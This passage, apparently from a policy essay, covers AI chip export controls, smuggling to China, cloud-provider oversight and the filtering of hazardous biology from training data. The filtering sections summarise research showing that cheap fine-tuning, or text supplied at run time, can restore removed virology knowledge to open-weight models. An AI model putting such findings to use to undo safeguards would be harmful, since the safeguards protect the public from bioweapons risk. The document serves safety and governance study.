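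The exemption for American users means that Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, as long as its supplier filed monthly reports. A Malaysian company building an identical one next door would have to wait for permission. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent diversion to China. For a safety limit it would be an odd exemption, since American companies own most of the world's compute and train many of the most capable models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), speaks of national security and technological leadership. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for all AI.)

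In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

### Selling the H200 to China

The United States has allowed China to buy some powerful chips. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, under a plan that included a 25% fee for the US government. The Justice Department announced charges over smuggling H100s and H200s the same day, as Savov reported in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips to China*. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

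Licence decisions are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures for China. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips there and the bureau had approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* adds that the figures run from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The bureau approved sales of 150,000 chips to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, although both companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies.

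The approved chips would amount to at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Huawei's projected output for all of 2026. Few seem to have arrived. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. Beijing's limits on purchases probably explain part of the gap between approvals and deliveries.

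### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Most of the known evidence of large-scale diversion comes from two cases. In one, US prosecutors charged several employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, in connection with $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. According to the indictment, as summarised in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the employees sold the servers to a front company that had no capacity to store or use so many, and brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment gives a figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million of servers allegedly reached China, but other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company well before the charges became public.

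The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It grew out of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in 2023, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Bloomberg found that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it counted the equivalent of about 86,000, and nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000.

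The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after finding signs of diversion through its monitoring, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singapore police inspected the company, and the Justice Department then took over the investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the two departments announced no charges against the company in their November 2026 statement. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

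Nvidia's refusal to sell may not have stopped the supply. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company at the heart of Jensen Huang scandal* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the listing, either directly from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia says the Commerce Department permitted it to ship to Megaspeed. If so, the department was approving sales to a company it suspected of smuggling.

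Washington blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted for months to act, but the decision belonged to Commerce. Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI Technology* (2026).

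Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, whom some US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Beijing called the claim groundless and that the US attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on the day the Trump administration blacklisted Megaspeed. CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports that Trump said he had persuaded the board and given it assurances on national security.

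### How much reaches China

Epoch AI estimates total chip smuggling in two ways, since every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China.

Epoch AI's first method starts from public allegations. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, with the combined computing power of roughly 282,000 H100s. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that power. Epoch AI then reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro hardware arrived there, and allows that none of the Megaspeed chips did.

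The largest adjustment is for smuggling that journalists and police have not discovered. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a discovery rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI considers rates across this range and uses about 25% as its middle value, partly because investigators detect roughly that share of tax evasion. This comparison is weak, and the result depends heavily on it.

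The second method is based on the grey market inside China, where journalists had found dozens of sellers, some with a few chips and others with thousands. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by estimated yearly sales per seller (204 to 12,000 chips), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The approach comes from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

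For both methods, a computer draws random values from each range thousands of times and records the totals. Epoch AI averages the two sets of results.

| Estimate of compute smuggled through 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
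| ChinaTalk, April 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

Averaging makes the combined range narrower than either range alone, which is reasonable only if the two methods have different errors. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also built on the CNAS study, so its similar figure is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, although its own model gives at least a 5% chance that it does not. Later allegations suggest a higher total. In 2026 the news site The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips to China, but Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*.

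Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on indictments or sellers. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap, because exporters have reason to hide the goods from Malaysian customs, while Chinese importers break no Chinese law by declaring them. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different treatment of goods in transit, and not every server contains restricted chips. If the entire $3.2 billion gap were AI servers at the prices in the Super Micro case, they would hold around 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those would probably be chips that Epoch AI has already counted.

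Counts based only on public documents are far smaller. The American research group C4ADS found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, in Chinese institutions' purchases over about six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold to China*. C4ADS (2026) says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

### Whether the control still works

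The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* argues that China's lack of domestic chipmaking no longer matters because it gets hardware elsewhere. Epoch AI's figures give this some support. Its median estimate implies that smuggled chips make up a third of the compute in China, and the top of its range implies more than half.

Still, 660,000 H100-equivalents is only about 3% of the world's stock, roughly what the American developer xAI alone had at the time. Smuggled servers can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if they could easily buy the servers legally. The licence figures are the best evidence of unmet demand. In six months, companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips, with about five times as much computing power as smugglers probably delivered in two years. Some of those requests may have been inflated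 or duplicated, but even half would be far more than the grey market supplied. Smugglers evade the control on a large scale, but it still greatly limits how much compute Chinese developers can get.

A safety limit could fail at a much lower level of leakage. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Running together at 40% of their peak speed, they could reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days. A training run a hundred times larger would take about nine months. Smuggling on this scale would make a low compute threshold almost impossible to enforce by controlling chip sales alone, though a much higher one might be enforceable for a time.

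### If the buyer's government enforced the limit too

The United States is trying to enforce export controls that most buyers' governments did not write. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, where authorities officially discourage buying American AI chips but reportedly often ignore grey-market imports. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud. Its police have charged four people and four companies over allegedly false claims about who would use servers from suppliers such as Dell and Super Micro.

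Under American pressure, Malaysia introduced permits in 2025 for the export and transit of powerful US AI chips, and in October 2026 its customs officers seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). They had seized 72 in June. But the Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it has no specific law to stop physical re-exports, so it is unclear how far the permit rule reaches.

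Under a shared safety limit, a buyer's government would have its own reasons to look for undeclared chips. It could require owners to register them, inspect data centres without a foreign state's permission, and punish unsafe use as well as illegal shipment. China could probably enforce such rules more easily than the United States can police its exports from outside. Journalists found dozens of chip sellers in China because the sellers were looking for customers, and Chinese police could presumably find them too. Once somebody had located its rack, Gigabyte needed only the serial numbers to trace it.

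Buyers would also have less reason to smuggle. A Chinese developer that could buy chips legally, by registering them and having its models tested, would avoid paying the grey-market premium. Those who still bought secretly would more likely be trying to avoid the safety rules, so investigators would have fewer and more serious cases to pursue. However, this depends on the United States being willing to sell on those terms, and a government that wanted to slow China down would be reluctant to do so.

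Local enforcement would fail if a government chose to protect its own developers. The United States may have delayed action against Megaspeed to protect relations with Beijing, even though the rule was its own. Other governments could also be tempted to delay when a safety limit threatened a national champion or an important investor. An agreement would therefore need to let each state check the others' records. Under the November rule, suppliers file monthly reports with Washington, while Malaysia's trade minister has had to ask Nvidia who its Malaysian buyers are.

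## Cloud providers and data centres

Many companies that buy Nvidia's chips rent them out over the network, so a complete list of buyers would not show who uses the chips. A cloud provider renting out chips deals with the user for months, measures what the user consumes and can stop the service at any time.

Several companies may stand between a chip and its user. One might own the building and supply the power, another might own the servers, and a third might rent those servers and resell time on them. The landlord sees only who its tenant is and how much power the tenant uses. The company running the servers can see how heavily the chips are used, but if it sells to a reseller, it may not know who the final customer is.

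*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compute provider" for any company that makes computing power available for AI, including one like Meta that mainly supplies itself. Under a narrower definition, Google could train a model on its own chips and no provider would have to report it, because there would be no customer. Several hyperscalers are also leading AI developers, so they would be checking themselves.

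### What a provider can see

Providers already collect much of the information a regulator would want, because they need it to bill customers and maintain their machines.

| What the provider can record | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Name and payment details | Who signed the contract, though not always who owns that company |
| Number of chips and the links between them | How large a model the customer could train in a given time |
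| Hours of use | The most operations the customer can have performed |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working |
| Network traffic | Whether the chips mostly exchange data with each other or with outside users |

Training a model and running it produce different patterns of computing and network activity. A large training run keeps all its chips busy continuously, and the chips exchange results every few seconds. Demand for a finished model varies with the time of day, and much of the traffic enters or leaves the data centre. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale use and estimate how much compute each consumed. A customer might disguise a training run with pauses or meaningless traffic, although it would have to pay for the wasted time. Their paper lists such evasion as an unsolved problem.

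The estimates would also be rough. At full speed, 4,000 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. Training runs typically reach perhaps 30 to 50% of peak speed, so the real total would be between 6 × 10²⁴ and just over 10²⁵. The provider could not tell from the hours alone whether its customer had crossed the European threshold for systemic risk, though power readings would narrow the range.

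Without reading the customer's code or data, a provider cannot tell what a model is for, what data went into it or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Confidential computing might eventually help. It runs a program in a part of the hardware that the provider cannot read, and the hardware issues a signed statement of which program ran. A developer could prove that it had run a test without showing anyone the model, but Heim and colleagues say this still needs research and development.

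### Four duties for providers

The idea of using cloud providers in this way comes from banking, where banks identify their customers, keep records of transactions, report suspicious ones and freeze accounts. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that compute providers should have to know their customers as banks do, and a year later they and six co-authors set out a fuller scheme in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can hold deposits, so a regulator would have fewer firms to supervise.

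**Customer checks** establish which company is renting the chips and who owns it. Heim and colleagues would exempt small customers, such as a student renting eight chips, and check only those with enough compute to build or run frontier models. Those customers' projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

**Record keeping** means logging who used how many chips and when. The provider would normally hand over the records only if the law required it. They would matter most after an accident, when investigators might need to find out who trained a model whose developer had kept no records.

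**Reporting** goes further, because the provider has to notify the authorities without being asked. A developer might say it is training several small models, each below the legal threshold. The provider would compare this with how the chips were actually used, ask for an explanation if 10,000 of them had run as a single system for a month, and refer the case to the regulator if the answer was unconvincing. For less risky customers, spot checks might be enough.

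**Cutting off service** is technically easy when the target is a whole account. Stopping one particular model is much harder, because the provider cannot identify it without looking at the customer's code or data. The provider could also take milder steps, such as slowing a job or withholding extra capacity until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Refusing capacity before a training run begins would cause more delay than cutting the customer off halfway, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and could resume elsewhere from the last one.

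Heim and colleagues also want providers to help protect model weights from theft. They judge current security good enough against opportunistic attackers but not against skilled and persistent ones. The same is true of the security of any records the provider keeps.

### American attempts to regulate rented chips

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in 2024 that left out American customers. Heim and colleagues argued for including them so that the government could see risks arising at home. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposed rule was closer to a safety limit than what followed, because providers would have had to report such training runs by foreign customers of any nationality.

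For years, US export controls covered the sale of chips far more clearly than their rental. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia has needed a licence to receive advanced chips since November 2023, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). But the same subsidiary could apparently rent those chips from another company in Malaysia. The bureau had advised that its export regulations did not cover computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies became large customers of foreign clouds, including American ones. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google.

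The bureau began to change course that May. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the bureau warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. The warning set no numerical limit, so suppliers had to judge the risk themselves.

Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it had not become law by mid-November. The bureau had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new powers, but then issued a remote-access rule without them. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced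 AI Chips* (2026), therefore questions whether the bureau has the authority for every part of the rule, so a court might narrow it.

### How the remote-access rule works

The bureau released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. For example, a data centre in Japan that rents 1,000 H100s to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company may need a licence to buy more chips because of that customer, even though Japan is not on the list of countries that need one.

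A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States if the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the 1,000 rented chips total 15.8 million, which is over the limit.

Moving half of the chips to another city would not necessarily reduce the compute counted under the rule, which adds up the compute in linked data centres. These are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives balancing workloads and replicating data between sites as examples.

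It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. WilmerHale counts the access of all covered companies together, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes access for a single company. Eight Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit, although none would come close alone.

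Our Japanese customer counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Suppliers must also ask whether anyone in a restricted country indirectly owns or controls a customer. The bureau says this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a data centre's non-Chinese customers if they train models for a Chinese company, help train them or supply the company with models.

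The chip seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, but the export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The seller has to obtain the results of the data centre's customer checks and be able to show them to the bureau. If the data centre refuses to provide them or doesn't know, the rule presumes that the seller has knowledge unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that sellers must now know their customers' customers. Data centres may have trouble answering because their existing contracts may not entitle them to the information, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

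The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If the Japanese data centre had bought its H100s for local customers and later switched them to the Chinese subsidiary, the bureau would treat that change of use as a transfer, even though no chip had moved, and the operator would need the licence. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn buyers of this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). American companies get no exemption for data centres they run abroad, although they are exempt from the new licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries.

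Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one by then face "future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer, or how the bureau will decide individual cases. The threat should work on operators that want more American hardware, but those that already have all the chips they need have less to lose, unless the bureau also finds a way to punish them for past use.

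There is one exception, for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, which only rank, filter or suggest products or content. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, and the supplier must report the arrangement. The bureau considers recommenders less dangerous, but a provider can hardly check that a customer is running nothing else, because both kinds of system run on the same chips and a customer such as ByteDance has uses for both. To be sure, the provider would probably have to look at the software.

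The older test, based on whether a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute, still applies. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. At a site with 10,000 H100s, Chinese customers could have used about 4,900 chips under that guidance, more than six times what the new rule allows without a licence. The older test is stricter only at sites with fewer than about 1,500 H100s.

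### What the threshold catches and misses

Newer chips reach 12 million TPP in much smaller numbers. These counts are from the National Law Review.

| Hardware | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 4 |

Comparing this with a safety threshold requires converting TPP into operations. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. At 40% utilisation, that falls to 3 × 10¹⁷. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the customer could perform around 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just under a quarter of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

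This is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. It would draw about 1 megawatt before cooling, while in May 2025 the bureau had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice as much every year without a licence. The low limit makes sense if the aim is to restrict China's total compute, but as a trigger for safety testing it would cover many customers whose models pose little risk.

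It would also miss some that matter, because the rule limits how much compute a customer can use at once, while the European threshold counts the total used in training. A Chinese company could stay just under 12 million TPP and still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would cut that time by about half.

A customer in more of a hurry could divide the work among several providers. Four unrelated providers with 750 H100s each could supply more than 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and each would be below the limit. Training a single model across four companies' data centres would be slow because the chips need to exchange results constantly. The bureau might also decide the sites had become linked. Dividing the work by stage is easier. One provider's chips could generate training data while another's trained the model, or the customer could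 move a half-trained model from one host to the next. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a common format so that an authority can add up a customer's use across providers.

The rule's biggest gap is inside the United States. It does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not left the country. Like the older chip controls, it also does not cover American and European developers, wherever they train.

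Much of the existing system of chip controls could still be used to enforce a shared safety limit. The United States has used its control over chips to make foreign data centres check their customers, without first asking the host governments. States that agreed on a safety limit could keep the duty to answer suppliers' questions and the licence required for a change of use, but base both on the size of a training run rather than the customer's nationality. The licence could then require an independent test of the model, and so could the contract for any large rental of computing power within the United States.

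### How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

Estimates of how much compute the rule affects are extremely uncertain, with one ranging from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress expects China to get a quarter of its compute through remote access by the end of 2026, and has estimated the rented amount for that year at about 1 million H100-equivalents.

The institute's two figures fit what others have found. If Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025, the country had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's projected output for 2026 would add 880,000. Another 1 million rented abroad would bring the total to 3.9 million, about a quarter of it rented. Further smuggling, legal imports and chips from other Chinese makers would lower the rented share somewhat.

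On the same assumptions, renting 670,000 would give a share of about a fifth, and renting 9 million would give three-quarters. Renting 9 million seems implausible, because that is 60% of the world's stock in January 2026. Most of that stock belonged to hyperscalers that also had to supply themselves and the leading American developers.

Rented compute is hard to measure because no goods cross a border. Customs records can show that chips arrived in Malaysia, but not who uses them. Outsiders can often estimate a data centre's power supply, but they have to guess the rest. A site with 100 megawatts for its servers could run about 80,000 H100s. If Chinese customers rent between 10 and 90% of them, the estimate of their share ranges from 8,000 to 72,000 chips. Newer chips would raise the upper end of the estimated computing power, since they do more computing with the same electricity.

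Estimates also depend on whether they count chips that Chinese companies have reserved, chips already installed for them or only chips they use, and on whether they include data centres the companies own abroad. Intermediaries like Megaspeed can hide the final customer. The new rule might reduce the uncertainty, at least for the US government, because operators above the limit have to apply for licences by February and suppliers relying on the recommender exception have to report it.

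### Malaysia's disclosure rules

In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that the country's data centres would have to disclose their power use and their imports of AI chips, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

Each figure is a check on the other. A data centre that has imported 20,000 H100s, for example, should draw around 25 megawatts before cooling when all the chips are running. If it draws only 5, most of them are idle or somewhere else. If it draws 50, it may have chips it has not declared, although ordinary servers could also explain the difference. Inspectors would have to visit to find out.

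Disclosure of this kind could have drawn attention to chips that were sent on to China. It would reveal much less about remote access, because a chip draws the same power whether the customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. Malaysia would also need the operators' customer records to learn who was training what. It could demand them under its own law, which would be a firmer basis for a shared safety limit than an American export rule. It could also apply the same duty to data centres with no American chips.

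### Privacy, trade secrets and customers who move

Customer checks and usage records could expose a great deal. Heim and colleagues answer this privacy objection mainly by limiting coverage to frontier developers. These are companies, and data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR protect individuals much more strictly than firms. Most of the information needed is also about quantities, such as chips and hours, and does not reveal what a model's users typed.

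The American rule does not follow this advice closely. Under the rule, a data centre is expected to check whether any of its customers has Chinese owners, however little compute that customer rents, and it has to share its findings with its chip supplier. A provider in France might reasonably object to giving Nvidia information about its customers that the US government could then ask to see. Under a shared safety limit, the provider could report to its own regulator instead, and the regulator could tell other governments only about customers above the threshold.

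Trade secrets are harder to protect. Competitors can use the size and timing of a training run to predict when a new model will appear, and Google, which supplies Anthropic with compute, also competes with it. Providers already know these details, so a reporting duty would mostly add the risk that officials leak them or that hackers steal them from a government database. That risk seems acceptable for a notice that a developer has passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Giving a foreign inspector access to the code would be riskier, and developers would strongly resist it.

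Customers may also move to a host that checks them less closely. Heim and colleagues say the success of their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, and they warn that strict rules could make American clouds less attractive to foreign governments. How easily a customer can move depends on how much computing power it needs. Clouds in dozens of countries offer AI chips, so a developer that wants 700 H100s could probably find another host within weeks. A developer that wants 100,000 linked chips has very few options, most of which are in the United States or belong to American companies.

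## Training data and the people and firms that supply it

A developer can take most training data without asking anyone, which isn't true of a large cluster of chips. Datasets are easy to copy, so a supplier has leverage only over data that few people hold or that nobody has produced yet.

| Data | Main suppliers | Can they withhold it after copying? | Safety limit it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
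| Web crawls | Common Crawl, developers' own crawlers | No | Duty to filter out hazardous topics |
| Licensed archives | Publishers, Reddit | Only new material | Filtering duties written into the licence |
| Human labelling and expert feedback | Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor | Only future work | Duty to report or refuse hazardous tasks |
| Outputs of other models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Only future outputs | Customer checks, tests of the new model |
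| Specialised scientific data | Laboratories, sequence databases | Only if it stays on secure servers | Access according to risk |

Common Crawl, an American non-profit, publishes free copies of billions of web pages, and researchers have built many public training sets from them. A website that blocks crawlers now cannot recall the copies already made. Licensed archives are only slightly easier to control. If Reddit refused to renew a developer's licence, the developer would lose access to new posts but keep any model already trained on the old ones. Most of these archives contain little that a safety regulator would want to keep from a model.

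Labelling contractors are more useful to a regulator, because they see what a developer wants its model to learn. People in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines do much of the routine work, while doctors, lawyers and programmers, many of them in the United States, write and grade harder examples. A safety limit could require a contractor to report an order for virologists to write training material on making a virus more transmissible. But customers can switch contractors quickly, as OpenAI did after Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Developers can also use models for some of the contractors' work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers for use in training.

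### Filtering out dangerous biology

A small part of the training data can matter far more than the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

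The filter searched for terms taken from 24,453 documents on such topics. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The stricter version deleted the rest, while a milder one used a small language model to keep harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with questions about hazardous biology, leaving out those that a model could answer from the answer options alone. When the models had to judge each answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

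Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to restore knowledge that was filtered out of its training data by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller dataset). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the relevant biology, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the best of the other safeguards.

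The protection failed when the models received the information at run time. Filtered models answered well when given a summary of a biology paper that contained the answer, so a model with a search tool could presumably look up what it had never learned. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented models from answering from the supplied text. No defence worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a good search tool could also find the text without the model.

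The computing power for such an attack is cheap, at about $50 for one fine-tuning run, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The dataset is harder to get. The one that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and the dataset was designed to be fairly harmless. A filter is therefore likely to last longer if the material it removes is hard to find elsewhere.

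### What later experiments found

Filtering training data seems to work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters by deleting individual tokens from the training data. Their largest filtered model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to a reduction in compute of only about 30 times.

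A developer can also train a model to be bad at a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. Restoring that knowledge to a 1-billion-parameter model took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did when the developers had only filtered the data.

The results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that these models matter because they cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. The larger models became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but kept almost all their ability elsewhere. However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for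 less than $80, using no more than 1.4 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the amount used in the original training.

That attack was cheap partly because the protein sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the data or the models may also be necessary. They also found that leaving some virus families out of the training data did little harm to performance on others, so restricting one family's data would probably reduce performance mainly on that family.

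Other evidence makes the benefits of filtering training data less certain. *ViroBench* (2026) found that one genetic model classified viruses well although its training data included no viral sequences, perhaps because the genomes of other organisms contain remnants of viruses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering whole scientific fields gives more durable protection than filtering niche topics. This is a problem for a shared safety limit, because countries and firms would agree most easily on the narrowest restrictions. Nobody has shown publicly how well filtering works in a frontier model.

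### Tiered access to pathogen data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose restricting new biological data according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of use |
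| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species or evade detection | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans transmissible, virulent or resistant to treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data. They could not take out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. About 1% of biological data would face restrictions, according to an estimate in *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with co-author Jassi Pannu.

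Each developer currently decides for itself what to leave out of its training data. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is dangerous. *BioTIER* (2026), which sorts biological questions by risk, recommends limiting some sensitive topics to verified scientists, but notes that nobody has systematically deployed such verification for AI.

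Many data holders would have to agree to the restrictions. The three largest public sequence databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, copy each other's contents daily, so a restriction at one would achieve little without the others. China's National Genomics Data Center, the laboratories that measure what mutations do, their funders, and journals that require scientists to publish their data would also have to join. GISAID, a database known for its influenza and coronavirus sequences, already requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues say their scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. The scheme would restrict American scientists as much as Chinese ones, unlike the chip controls.

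*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the objection that restrictions would slow the response to an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But scientists published the coronavirus genome in January 2020, weeks before the World Health Organization declared an emergency, so the board would have to decide within days and on little evidence.

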